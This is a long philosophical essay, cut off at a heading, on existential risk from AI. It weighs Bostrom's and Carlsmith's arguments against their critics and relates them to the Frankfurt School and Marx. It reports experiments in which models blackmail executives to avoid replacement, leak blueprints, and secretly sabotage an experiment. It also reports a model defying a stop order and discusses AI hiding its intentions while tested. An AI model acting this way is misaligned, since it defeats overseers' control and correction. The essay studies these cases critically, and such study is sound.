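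Bostrom thinks that even a machine with a pointless goal would probably be dangerous, because some means are useful for so many ends that agents with very different goals would all have reason to want them. He calls this *instrumental convergence*, and lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi can calculate more of them if nobody switches it off and if it has more computers. It would therefore have a reason to act against human beings, who might switch it off and who control a lot of matter it could use.

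Anthropic's blueprint experiment provides some support for this, since Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints under every goal the researchers tried. But it leaked them far more often under some goals than others, so a goal's content seems to matter more than the paperclip story implies.

Finally, the agent has to overcome human resistance. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary computer chip runs at about two billion cycles a second. Software can also copy itself, and a computer can be as large as a warehouse. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system that got far enough ahead this way might be able to dominate the world. It might also behave well until it was strong enough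 to stop pretending.

Ough reports that Sam Altman, who went on to co-found OpenAI, called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom was more tentative than his reputation suggests. Bostrom wrote that one could "begin to see the outlines of an argument" for fearing catastrophe as the default outcome, but he never set the argument out formally.

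### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He removed some of the parts that critics found hardest to believe. His version doesn't require a sudden intelligence explosion or a single machine that rules the world. He notes that chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them, even though no single human rules the world.

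The argument concerns AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
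| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

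Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to put much weight on any of the numbers. Optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Some of Carlsmith's figures are now out of date. Companies in 2026 are clearly very keen to build capable agents, and few people would still give only a 65% chance that such systems will be possible by 2070. Someone who treats both of those premises as settled, and keeps his other four numbers, gets about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe.

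Multiplying premises can also understate the risk. Each extra step lowers the product, even when the steps are closely connected, and a catastrophe might happen by a route that skips one of them. Carlsmith therefore regarded his product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

### How much of this is economics?

Two of the six premises are partly about the economy. One concerns the incentives to build, and the other is that somebody deploys a dangerous system and it does enormous damage. Carlsmith thought developers would have good reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar accident, but he expected the less responsible ones to take the risk for profit or advantage, and the rest to feel pressure to follow so they weren't left behind. Most of the harm would fall on other people, many not yet born, so it would hardly appear in a company's accounts.

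Suppose a different economic order halved both probabilities, from 80% to 40% and from 65% to 32.5%. The product, which is the probability of permanent catastrophe, would fall to a quarter of its former value, about 1.3%. That would be an enormous gain for a reform that involved no technical work on AI, but the remaining risk would still be far higher than anyone would accept from a power station.

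The halving is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how a different economy would change these numbers. It may well be too large a reduction for the premise about incentives. Carlsmith gave that premise 80% mainly because he expected planning and awareness to be useful for many tasks that people want done, and a cooperative or a planning ministry would have such tasks too. But the calculation doesn't change the premise about the difficulty of alignment, which is also partly economic. That premise compares safe systems with unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, and a very profitable system looks attractive. In a shorter version of the argument that didn't assume strong incentives, Carlsmith lowered the probability of the alignment premise from 40% to 35%.

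### What agentic misalignment adds

Carlsmith predicted in his report that if controlling the goals of AI agents is a real problem, people will probably see "warning shots" first, in systems too weak to do lasting harm. His examples were agents that lie to people, break out of contained environments and get unauthorised access to resources. By the summer of 2026, researchers or developers had reported all three. These incidents are evidence for the premise about the difficulty of alignment, and stronger evidence than they would be if nobody had predicted them.

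It says much less about the later premises. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and Carlsmith saw a very large gap between that and the end of human control. Getting and keeping power is much harder than wanting it, because an agent needs computers, money and somewhere to hide, and it would face defenders with AI systems of their own.

Carlsmith also didn't expect warnings to be enough. Developers who punish a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies they can't detect. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the world's emissions are still a problem. But people have also held back from technologies they could have pursued. He mentions human cloning, and the retreat from nuclear power in countries like the United States after several accidents.

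Carlsmith expected fewer warning shots from more capable agents, whether or not they were safe, because such agents are better at predicting what their developers will catch. But if bad behaviour shows that agents are dangerous, and good behaviour is consistent with their being either safe or cunning, observation can hardly count against the theory. Researchers can address this by looking for differences between safety and cunning. In one such test, they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. Its blackmail rate rose only slightly, whereas one would expect a much larger rise if the model had simply been hiding its intentions.

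### Near-certainty, and a change of direction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument much more bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, and so can't choose what the systems will end up wanting. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy, but people then invented sweeteners that contain none. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise leave it with wants that match helpfulness only under conditions like those of its training. A superintelligence with such wants, they argue, would have no use for people and be able to defeat them. They call for an international halt to work on superintelligence.

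Yudkowsky and Soares think an existential catastrophe is close to certain if somebody builds superintelligence with something like present methods. This amounts to putting Carlsmith's premises on alignment, damage and disempowerment near 100%, where he put them at 40%, 65% and 40%. Most of the disagreement inside the existential-risk camp is about those three numbers, and above all about whether a mostly well-behaved system would be good enough. Carlsmith thought that strong training against visible power-seeking, together with limits on what a system can do, might help a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares think that small errors in a superintelligence's goals are fatal and that nobody gets a second attempt.

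In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposed that companies develop human-level and more advanced AI under government rules, with people and states around the world able to buy shares in them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he set aside the vast number of future lives and considered only people now alive. They will all die if nothing changes, and superintelligence might give them much longer and better lives. He therefore compared building it to a dangerous operation on a patient with a fatal illness, and found that under many assumptions the patient should accept considerable risk. His models often favoured moving quickly until the technology was nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

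So the person who did most to establish the existential-risk framing doesn't draw the conclusion his readers usually draw from it. A critic of capitalism would also notice that he proposes spreading control of AI by selling more shares.

### Would such an agent really seek power?

Several philosophers have doubts about instrumental convergence. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, will have goals that nobody can predict. He treats Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desires and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do.

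Gallow mainly argues that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, but few of them try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. If all Sia wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, then every minute she spends gathering resources delays the milk. Across the range of possible desires, Gallow finds that rationality favours leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and choosing acts that leave more choices open later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He thinks these results "at best weakly support" the conclusion that catastrophe is likely.

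Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that most of Gallow's analysis concerns single decisions, whereas an AI takeover would be a long series of them, over which a slight preference for keeping options open could matter more. The critics also disagree with each other about goal preservation, the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow had confirmed. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

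Sharadin raises another objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that the convergence argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise him as saying that a great deal of power doesn't generally promote a goal better than a moderate amount. They answer that this depends on whether the goal is open-ended. Someone who wants to have fun tonight doesn't need to control a continent, but an agent that wants to maximise pleasure, with no limit of time or place, could always use more power. They think companies will have strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals, and add that taking control might take very little effort for a sufficiently superior agent.

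An AI might also have no settled goal and instead act on a mix of habits learned in training. This fits the comparison of a language model to an actor better than the paperclip machine example. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system able to do any intellectual job must be able to plan, and that planning will reveal when power would help. People also act on a mix of habits, and this hasn't stopped some of them from trying to conquer the world.

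Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He concludes that the idea that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may not help much with prediction, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. If he is right, instrumental convergence is less informative about the agents researchers can test today than about agents that nobody can test safely.

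The argument so far assumes that an AI's goals are unknown, but in practice they aren't random. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe in *AI Survival Stories* that the major laboratories want to sell AI workers to companies. A good AI worker will have to care about its company's success, and companies are already in conflict, often where one side's gain is the other's loss. On this account, training will tend to produce agents that promote some people's interests against other people's. This step in the philosophers' case for existential risk could also appear in a critique of capitalism.

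### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and his colleagues ask instead how humanity might survive. They find four main possibilities, any one of which would be enough. Science might hit a barrier before AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. The world might ban the dangerous research. Powerful AI might have goals that give it no reason to destroy people. Or people might always manage to detect and disable the systems that do have a reason.

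They see a problem with each. AI has been improving quickly, with a great deal of money and talent behind it. Rivals would have to agree to a ban that they all stand to gain by breaking. AI systems and people would compete for scarce resources and for control. Monitoring would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, while developers responded to every safe system by building a more powerful one.

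If each safeguard had a 50% chance of working once the others had failed, the risk would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The estimate would fall below 1% for someone who was 69% confident in each of the four, or more than 99% confident in any one. This calculation is useful because, to do it, optimists have to state which safeguards they are relying on. Someone who is sure that extinction is science fiction may never have decided whether to trust a technical barrier, a treaty or good engineering.

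The list of four survival stories may be incomplete. Leonard Dung suggested a case in which many powerful AI systems exist and the well-behaved ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth possibility and agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound, but the results aren't directly comparable, because Carlsmith's estimate only covers the period up to 2070, while the survival stories have to hold for a few thousand years.

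Surviving in one of these ways might not end the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a superhuman AI that does exactly what its operators want would give them more power than anybody should be trusted with. Successful alignment could lead directly to the scenario Bostrom described in 2002, in which the owners of the first superintelligence decide everyone's future.

### Has anyone observed any of this?

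Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, thinks philosophers have spent long enough on the logic and should look at the empirical record. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), he examines the proposed steps from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and concludes that nobody has observed any of them in the sixty years since Good's paper. AI progress followed smooth curves as companies bought more computing power. Human researchers made every major advance in model design. Models that tried to improve themselves made modest gains for a cycle or two and then stopped improving. El Louadi also thinks the fear of extinction distracts from the companies' power.

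In the paper, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi quoted with approval a review which found that humans controlled everything relevant to self-improvement "at every stage". That no longer describes how a leading laboratory works, although people still supervise what Claude does. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It also reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September.

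His statement that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" was already doubtful when he made it, because Anthropic had published the blackmail experiment months earlier. It is harder to defend now, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's hidden sabotage of an experiment was strategic in any ordinary sense of the word, whatever was going on inside the model.

One of El Louadi's statistical arguments was weak from the start. He reports that annual spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while annual gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. He reads this as diminishing returns. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

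Other parts of El Louadi's case still stand. No AI system has improved itself in a sustained, open-ended way without people directing the work, and a company whose model leads a quarter of its research has not had an intelligence explosion. People still pay for the chips and decide what to train. No misaligned agent has caused anything close to a catastrophe. El Louadi also said that standard techniques had sharply reduced the failures developers measured. Later results from the blackmail test support him, though researchers have since found other failures in newer models.

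El Louadi argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of the idea. But for most of that time, no machine could have done a day's AI research, so believers and sceptics alike would have expected no explosion, and its absence in those years favours neither side. The years in which models do a large share of the research, which began in 2026 by Anthropic's figures, are a much better test.

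## In what sense could this be a problem of human reason?

Bostrom's paperclip machine is very good at working out how to make paperclips but does not evaluate whether anyone needs more of them. Philosophers criticized this way of thinking in people long before machines were capable of it. In the 1940s the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who had fled the Nazis, argued that modern societies used reason to get things done but no longer to decide what was worth doing.

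If they were right, an agent that blackmails an executive to protect its goal has a fault its makers already had. Other writers make the simpler claim that AI models misbehave because they learned from records of human misbehaviour. People often treat these two claims as one, but each needs different evidence.

### Horkheimer on means and ends

In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer suggests that an ordinary person, if asked to explain reason, would probably say that reasonable things are useful things. He calls this *subjective reason*, though it is better known as *instrumental reason*. It consists of classifying, inferring and calculating to fit the right means to a given end.

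Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists believed that the world itself had a rational order, and that a person's life was reasonable to the degree that it fitted that order. This *objective reason* included calculation, but only as a part. It dealt mainly with questions such as what the greatest good is.

Suppose two people disagree about whether a town should build a park or a car park. If both want more shoppers in the centre, they can settle the matter by using subjective reason to work out which option would bring more. If one wants shoppers and the other wants somewhere quiet to sit, they can't use subjective reason to choose between those aims. Someone who believed in objective reason would think they could still find out which aim was better.

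Horkheimer didn't think capitalism had started the narrowing of reason. Both kinds of reason had existed from the beginning, and the critical thinking that undermined superstition later undermined the idea of an objective good too. Eventually, saying that justice is better than injustice sounded as empty as saying that red is more beautiful than blue. Capitalism matters here because once people stopped using reason to judge ends, they used it to serve whatever ends they already had. Horkheimer describes ideas turning into labour-saving devices and thought becoming part of production. His earlier essay *End of Reason* had already described reason as the "optimum adaptation of means to ends", equally indispensable in business and in war.

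He thought the political consequences were severe. Many people had accepted human rights as a good instrument for controlling governments and keeping the peace. If powerful economic groups later found a dictatorship more useful, the only rational objection would be that it might damage their own interests.

### From mastering nature to managing people

Horkheimer moved to the Los Angeles area in 1941 and worked there with the philosopher Theodor Adorno, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, they wanted to explain how cultural progress could turn into its opposite. They used "enlightenment" to mean the whole effort to free people from fear by understanding and controlling the world, and they thought this effort had produced a new kind of subjection.

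They argue, roughly, that to control nature, people learn to treat things as interchangeable specimens that they can count and use. Since people are part of nature too, the same methods work on them, in factories and on battlefields. They also argue that anyone who wants to control the world has to control themselves first, by suppressing whatever gets in the way of the plan.

Horkheimer and Adorno's best-known illustration is Homer's story of the Sirens, which they saw as an early picture of an employer and his workers. The Sirens' beautiful song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus stops his crew's ears with wax and orders them to row. He has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen without being able to follow the song. The ship gets past, but the rowers never hear the song, and Odysseus can listen only as a prisoner.

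They connected the argument to capitalism by describing modern technical knowledge as a method for exploiting other people's labour, available to any entrepreneur. But if Odysseus was already exploiting labour this way, the problem predates late capitalism by nearly three thousand years, and abolishing private companies might not solve it. Their interpretation of a poem also can't establish that control over nature has to become control over people. Measles vaccination, for example, is a form of control over nature that makes most people who receive it freer.

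### Marcuse's driver

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the group, made a closer connection with the modern economy. In a 1941 essay he described a man driving across the country, choosing his route from a highway map and following signs that show where to slow down and where to stop to admire the view. Everything works, and he would be a fool to ignore the signs. Marcuse called this *technological rationality*. Under it, the reasonable thing is always to adjust to the system, and a person who does so gradually loses the habit of asking whether the system is a good one.

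In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse argued that technological societies replace the personal dependence of a serf, who knew which lord he served, with dependence on an "objective order of things", which includes economic laws. No one person gives the orders, so people have nobody to rebel against. Large corporations supply both a comfortable life and the wants that make people work for it. Marcuse called the result a "democratic unfreedom".

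Marcuse thought a different society could make technology serve human purposes. As Delanty and Harris (2021) point out in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, he did not want to go back to a time before machines. In 1968 Jürgen Habermas, the leading philosopher of the Frankfurt School's next generation, disagreed with what he took to be Marcuse's hope for a new kind of science. He thought technology was about technical control in any society. Applied to AI, Marcuse's position suggests that a better society might build a better sort of agent, while Habermas's suggests that it would build much the same agent but be more careful about what it let the agent decide.

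Giannakakis makes a present-day version of the complaint in *Relentless reason is our only weapon against the machines*. He accepts that medicine and engineering depend on optimisation, but objects when efficiency and predictability become the main standards for judging culture, thought and people.

### An agent that cannot question its goal

AI researchers define rationality in almost the words Horkheimer used for subjective reason. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who defines a rational agent as one that acts to maximise *expected utility*. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome. For each action, it multiplies these numbers by the outcomes' probabilities and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total.

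Suppose an agent wants to avoid replacement, and assigns success a utility of 1 and failure 0. In this invented example, an appeal to the board has a 20% chance of working and blackmail has a 60% chance, so the agent chooses blackmail, with an expected utility of 0.6 rather than 0.2. The designers then subtract 0.5 from any outcome that involves blackmail. This lowers its expected utility to 0.1, and the agent writes to the board instead. But if the agent finds a more embarrassing secret that raises blackmail's chance of success to 80%, the expected utility rises to 0.3, and the agent goes back to blackmail. The penalty discourages blackmail without ruling it out. An infinite penalty would rule it out, but the calculation would still have no step at which the agent could discover that its goal was a bad one.

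This is purely instrumental reason. Horkheimer described economic groups that reasoned the same way and would hold back from dictatorship only if it endangered their own interests.

The Frankfurt School's description fits the paperclip machine better than it fits the agents that companies sell. A language model has no table of utilities, and it can discuss at length whether its goal is a good one. In the 2026 experiments, several models objected on moral grounds to what their employers wanted.

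Bostrom and the Frankfurt School also explain the paperclip machine differently. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence of any level could serve a pointless goal, whatever society it came from. The Frankfurt School thought reason had become separated from ends in the course of human history. Both may be right, since something that is always possible can still become common under particular conditions. Anyone with teeth can get tooth decay, for example, but it became very common once sugar was cheap. Bostrom's and Horkheimer's views conflict only if judging ends is part of intelligence itself, so that a machine much cleverer than people would also have to be wiser about what to want.

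### Does the case for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon reduce the standard case for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but think "intelligence" must mean something different in each for both to be true.

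A machine would need *general* intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control. A chess program with superhuman skill is no threat because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone switches it off. But general intelligence also lets people ask whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide to lose. The second premise is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, meaning skill at reaching given goals.

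Müller and Cannon imagine an enormously improved Go program. Defenders of the standard argument for existential risk from AI expect it to work out that it could bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first two conclusions but not the third. They conclude that nobody has yet produced a sound version of the argument, though they allow that a powerful instrumental system could still do great damage.

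In reply, Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that all intelligence is instrumental. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could ask whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would need some standard for "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its present goal. It would make an exception if, for example, a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find, but promised to maintain a mountain of them if the maximiser changed its goal. The maximiser would then agree because that would leave more paperclips.

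Häggström also distinguishes the ability to consider a thought from the ability to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" only means "winning more games of Go", then a more intelligent Go program will be more certain that killing everyone is no worse than sparing them, provided it wins as many games either way.

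Horkheimer had already described this reasoning. From the subjective point of view, he wrote, people can compare two aims only if both serve a third. Häggström presents this as the logic of any intelligent agent, but for Horkheimer it described reason after it had lost the ability to judge aims in themselves. Häggström even suggests that our habit of revising our goals may be a symptom of confusion about what we want.

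He admits that his argument would fail if there were objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would make the agent act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, though he can't rule it out. Even if they did, that might not save anyone. Bostrom once considered the possibility that maximising pleasure is the one true morality. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom proposed that it leave the Milky Way to us.

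Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, focuses on whether knowing what is right leads to acting on it. A person can write excellent papers on ethics without caring about it, and so could a machine. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards this view. But Dung argues that the view is only about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, these philosophers would deny that it had been sincere, but that would not make the machine any less dangerous.

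Dung adds some evidence from engineering. In reinforcement learning, developers set a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles endlessly because that scored points, and doing this took real skill. Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire very broad abilities by training on an arbitrary reward.

These replies answer most of Müller and Cannon's argument, but they also show that the standard argument needs the additional premise that reflection won't reliably lead a very intelligent agent to decent goals. The behaviour of today's models supports this premise a little. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) note in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that some models in the blackmail experiment acknowledged the ethical constraints and broke them anyway. Those models were not superintelligent, and greater intelligence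 might conceivably lead a model to act on the constraints it acknowledges, but nobody has given a good reason to expect that.

### Was there ever an objective reason to lose?

David Hume would have denied that reason had gone into eclipse, because he thought it had never set ends. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that we use reason to discover facts and means, while our desires set our ends. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. If Hume was right, nothing is wrong with the paperclip machine's reason or with ours. According to Müller and Cannon, Bostrom said that Hume's theory supports the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis doesn't need it.

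Horkheimer answers mostly by pointing to the consequences of treating ultimate values as only preferences. On that view, he argues, even a decent man like Bertrand Russell, who held it, has no right to call anything horrible. But a theory can have unwelcome consequences and still be true. Horkheimer doesn't show that objective reason exists, and he concedes that its old concepts now sound mythological.

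Much of the critics' case does not depend on a belief in a rational order of the universe. Hume's followers also criticise ends, by testing them against other things a person wants. Someone who works eighty hours a week for the sake of the children may notice that they never see the children. A company can organise itself so that nobody, or at least nobody with any authority, ever has that sort of thought, and a Humean can object to that.

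### Højme on whose survival matters

Some critics apply the Frankfurt School's ideas to Bostrom's own reasoning. In *Whose Survival?*, Højme (2019) argues that Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first shows enlightenment turning back into myth. In Højme's view, it places arithmetic about future lives beyond question and obscures actual people by grouping everyone into a single category, "Earth-originating intelligent life".

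Højme imagines that an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and that the only escape is by spacecraft. The seats would surely go to the rich and well connected, much as Cold War governments planned to save their own leaders. Humanity would survive even though most people would die. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Butler, Højme asks whose deaths would count as a loss. In his paraphrase, Adorno scorns space travel because it distracts from late capitalism, which can't keep its promise to save people from nature, death and calamity.

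The asteroid example is a good criticism of the word "humanity" but a weak argument about risk, because people without seats have more reason than anyone to want the asteroid stopped. The attack on arithmetic, like the worry about fanaticism, has little force against someone who fears for people now alive. Højme also exaggerates the arithmetic by treating extinction as "infinitely worse" than the death of 99.9% of humanity. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose argument Bostrom uses, thought only that it would be very much worse.

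Højme is more interesting on how a superintelligence should get its values. Bostrom reasoned that most philosophers must be wrong about ethics, since no ethical theory has the support of most of them. He suggested that people might do well to leave some of the work of choosing values to the machine and then review its suggestions. Højme objects that the reviewers would need to know which values matter most, which was the original question. Still, Bostrom's proposal treats ends as open to discussion, though it would give a machine part of the job of choosing them, a job Horkheimer thought human reason had abandoned.

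### Habermas against his teachers

Habermas made a more damaging objection in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), where he argued that Horkheimer and Adorno's critique had grown to cover all reason, including their own. If reason is nothing but domination, then so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and readers have no grounds for believing it.

The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends the book against this kind of reading. Horkheimer and Adorno said they wanted "to prepare the way for a positive conception of enlightenment". *Redeeming Reason* also quotes Adorno's view that people should neither worship rationality nor reject it outright. These statements show that Horkheimer and Adorno didn't want to abolish reason, but they don't supply the positive conception, and the two never wrote the book that would have done so.

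Habermas thought reason survives in ordinary conversation, whenever people try to reach agreement and accept the better argument. They can discuss ends this way as well as means, without needing Plato's cosmic order. He called this *communicative action* and contrasted it with *strategic* action, in which people try to get their way by bargaining, authority or hidden agendas. Anyone who speaks in good faith implicitly claims that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by norms others could accept.

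In 2024, critics applied these three tests to the argument that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, and concluded that it failed all three. They thought the argument was untrue, because they held that intelligence belongs to living people who share a world and can't arise from computation alone. They doubted that everyone who makes the argument is sincere, since many stand to profit. And they thought it wrong to base policy for the whole world on Western individualism and on calculations about the distant future.

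The first objection is the least convincing. These critics wrote that AI can no more pose an existential risk by itself than any other material object can. But in an experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote to investors from its owner's laptop after he had told it to stop, which no ordinary object could do. That is a long way from extinction, but an agent can do it without sharing anybody's world. The doubt about sincerity, like Seymour's, doesn't affect how large the danger is. The critics are more convincing when they object that most of the people AI will affect have had no part in discussing what it is for, an objection that applies equally to the companies' plans for a glorious future.

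### Have the models simply learned from us?

Sornette and colleagues say the human fault lies in our conduct. A language model learns from contracts, treaties, quarrels, histories and everyday talk, and they think it picks up the whole range of ways people deal with one another. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory, which sorts relationships into four basic kinds: sharing within a group, ranking by authority, taking equal turns, and exchanging at a price.

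On their account, blackmail combines authority with price: one party has the power to impose terms and offers its silence for sale. They think it differs only in degree from unequal treaties, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts from monopolies. A model with damaging information, a hostile opponent and no way out does what people have often done in that position. Training can make cooperative behaviour more likely, but they expect the coercive patterns to remain underneath and return under pressure, much as self-control fails in tired or frightened people. They therefore want governments to concentrate on who controls AI, how fast companies deploy it and what those companies are legally accountable for.

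This is an argument that Sornette and colleagues didn't test. Anthropic's "Teaching Claude Why" supports part of it, because it also traced the blackmail to human text. But it traced it mainly to science fiction about rebellious machines, which hardly anyone would call a record of how people behave. Very few employees who learn that they are about to lose their jobs blackmail the boss, even when they know a damaging secret, so a model that resorts to blackmail 96% of the time is not accurately reproducing human behavior.

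The idea that models mirror human writing also can't explain why some models in the same test rarely blackmailed anyone, even though developers had presumably trained them all on broadly similar text. Differences in later training, or in how each model interpreted the scenario, must account for most of the variation.

The results are mixed on whether the bad patterns can go away. Training removed nearly all the blackmail, but a little returned when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, which fits the idea that some coercive tendency remains. Later models failed in new ways. Sornette and colleagues would expect this, but so would anyone who thinks training always leaves gaps.

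Even if models mirror human conduct, it doesn't follow that they mirror capitalism, because unequal treaties and extortion are much older. Market pricing is also only one of the four types of relationship Fiske describes, and blackmail needs authority as well.

### What would the critique of reason predict?

The critique of reason implies a prediction about AI agents, although, unlike the mirror theory, it was never meant to forecast what a machine would do. If AI agents are instrumental reason in pure form, they should pursue any goal with about equal ruthlessness and never object to the goal itself.

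Neither expectation has held up well. Claude Opus 4's readiness to leak blueprints depended heavily on its goal, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment after objecting to it on moral grounds. Gemini's behaviour looked more like excessive confidence about ends than indifference to them. Horkheimer wanted people to recover the ability to judge ends, but an agent with that ability may deceive the people it works for because it disapproves of their ends.

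In Anthropic's training, teaching a model to reason about its values worked much better than teaching it merely to decline. This result is more encouraging for the critics, since it suggests that some practice in thinking about ends makes an agent safer. But Anthropic chose the values, and a Frankfurt School theorist would ask who had discussed them with Anthropic.

The critique is more useful for explaining why agents get the goals they do. Marcuse's driver follows the signs because doing so is plainly sensible, and a manager who tells an agent to maximise sales is probably in much the same position. Researchers would have to study companies to test this explanation, since the agents in the experiments got their goals from the researchers running them.

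## Is capitalism itself the misaligned system?

A manager who tells an AI agent to maximise sales has rarely chosen that goal independently. The board wants sales to grow, and shareholders can put their money elsewhere if sales don't. Some critics see this whole arrangement as a machine with a bad goal, built long before computers, and misaligned AI as its latest product. Most of the theory behind this view comes from Karl Marx.

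### Money, commodity, more money

In *Capital, Volume One* (1867), Marx distinguished two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. Marx abbreviated this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The peasant wanted clothes, and can stop once he has them. A merchant starts with money. He buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. His only reason for trading is the extra £10. Marx wrote this exchange as M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM, and called the increase, ΔM, *surplus-value*.

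The £110 differs from the £100 only in amount, so the merchant has as much reason to trade again as he had the first time. A peasant can wear only so many coats, but no sum of money completes the merchant's business. Aristotle, whom Marx cited, had already contrasted running a household, which takes a limited stock of useful things, with making money, which has no limit.

Greed alone wouldn't explain why capitalists keep accumulating wealth, since every society has had greedy people. Marx considered a miser's love of wealth for its own sake a personal quirk, but he attributed the capitalist's to a social mechanism driven by competition.

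Suppose two cotton mills each start with £100,000 and make a profit of 10% a year. One owner reinvests everything, while the other thinks £10,000 a year is plenty and spends it. After ten years the first mill has about £259,000 of capital and the second still has £100,000. If bigger mills can spin cheaper thread, the first owner can now sell at a price that ruins the second. The second owner therefore had to grow just to keep what he had. Marx called such pressures "external coercive laws" because they act on a capitalist regardless of what he wants.

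Competitive pressures don't affect every business equally. A barber with regular customers can stay the same size for forty years, and a monopolist can relax. Frontier AI is near the other extreme, because each new model costs an enormous amount and a company that stops building them will soon be selling an outdated one.

### Is a company an optimiser?

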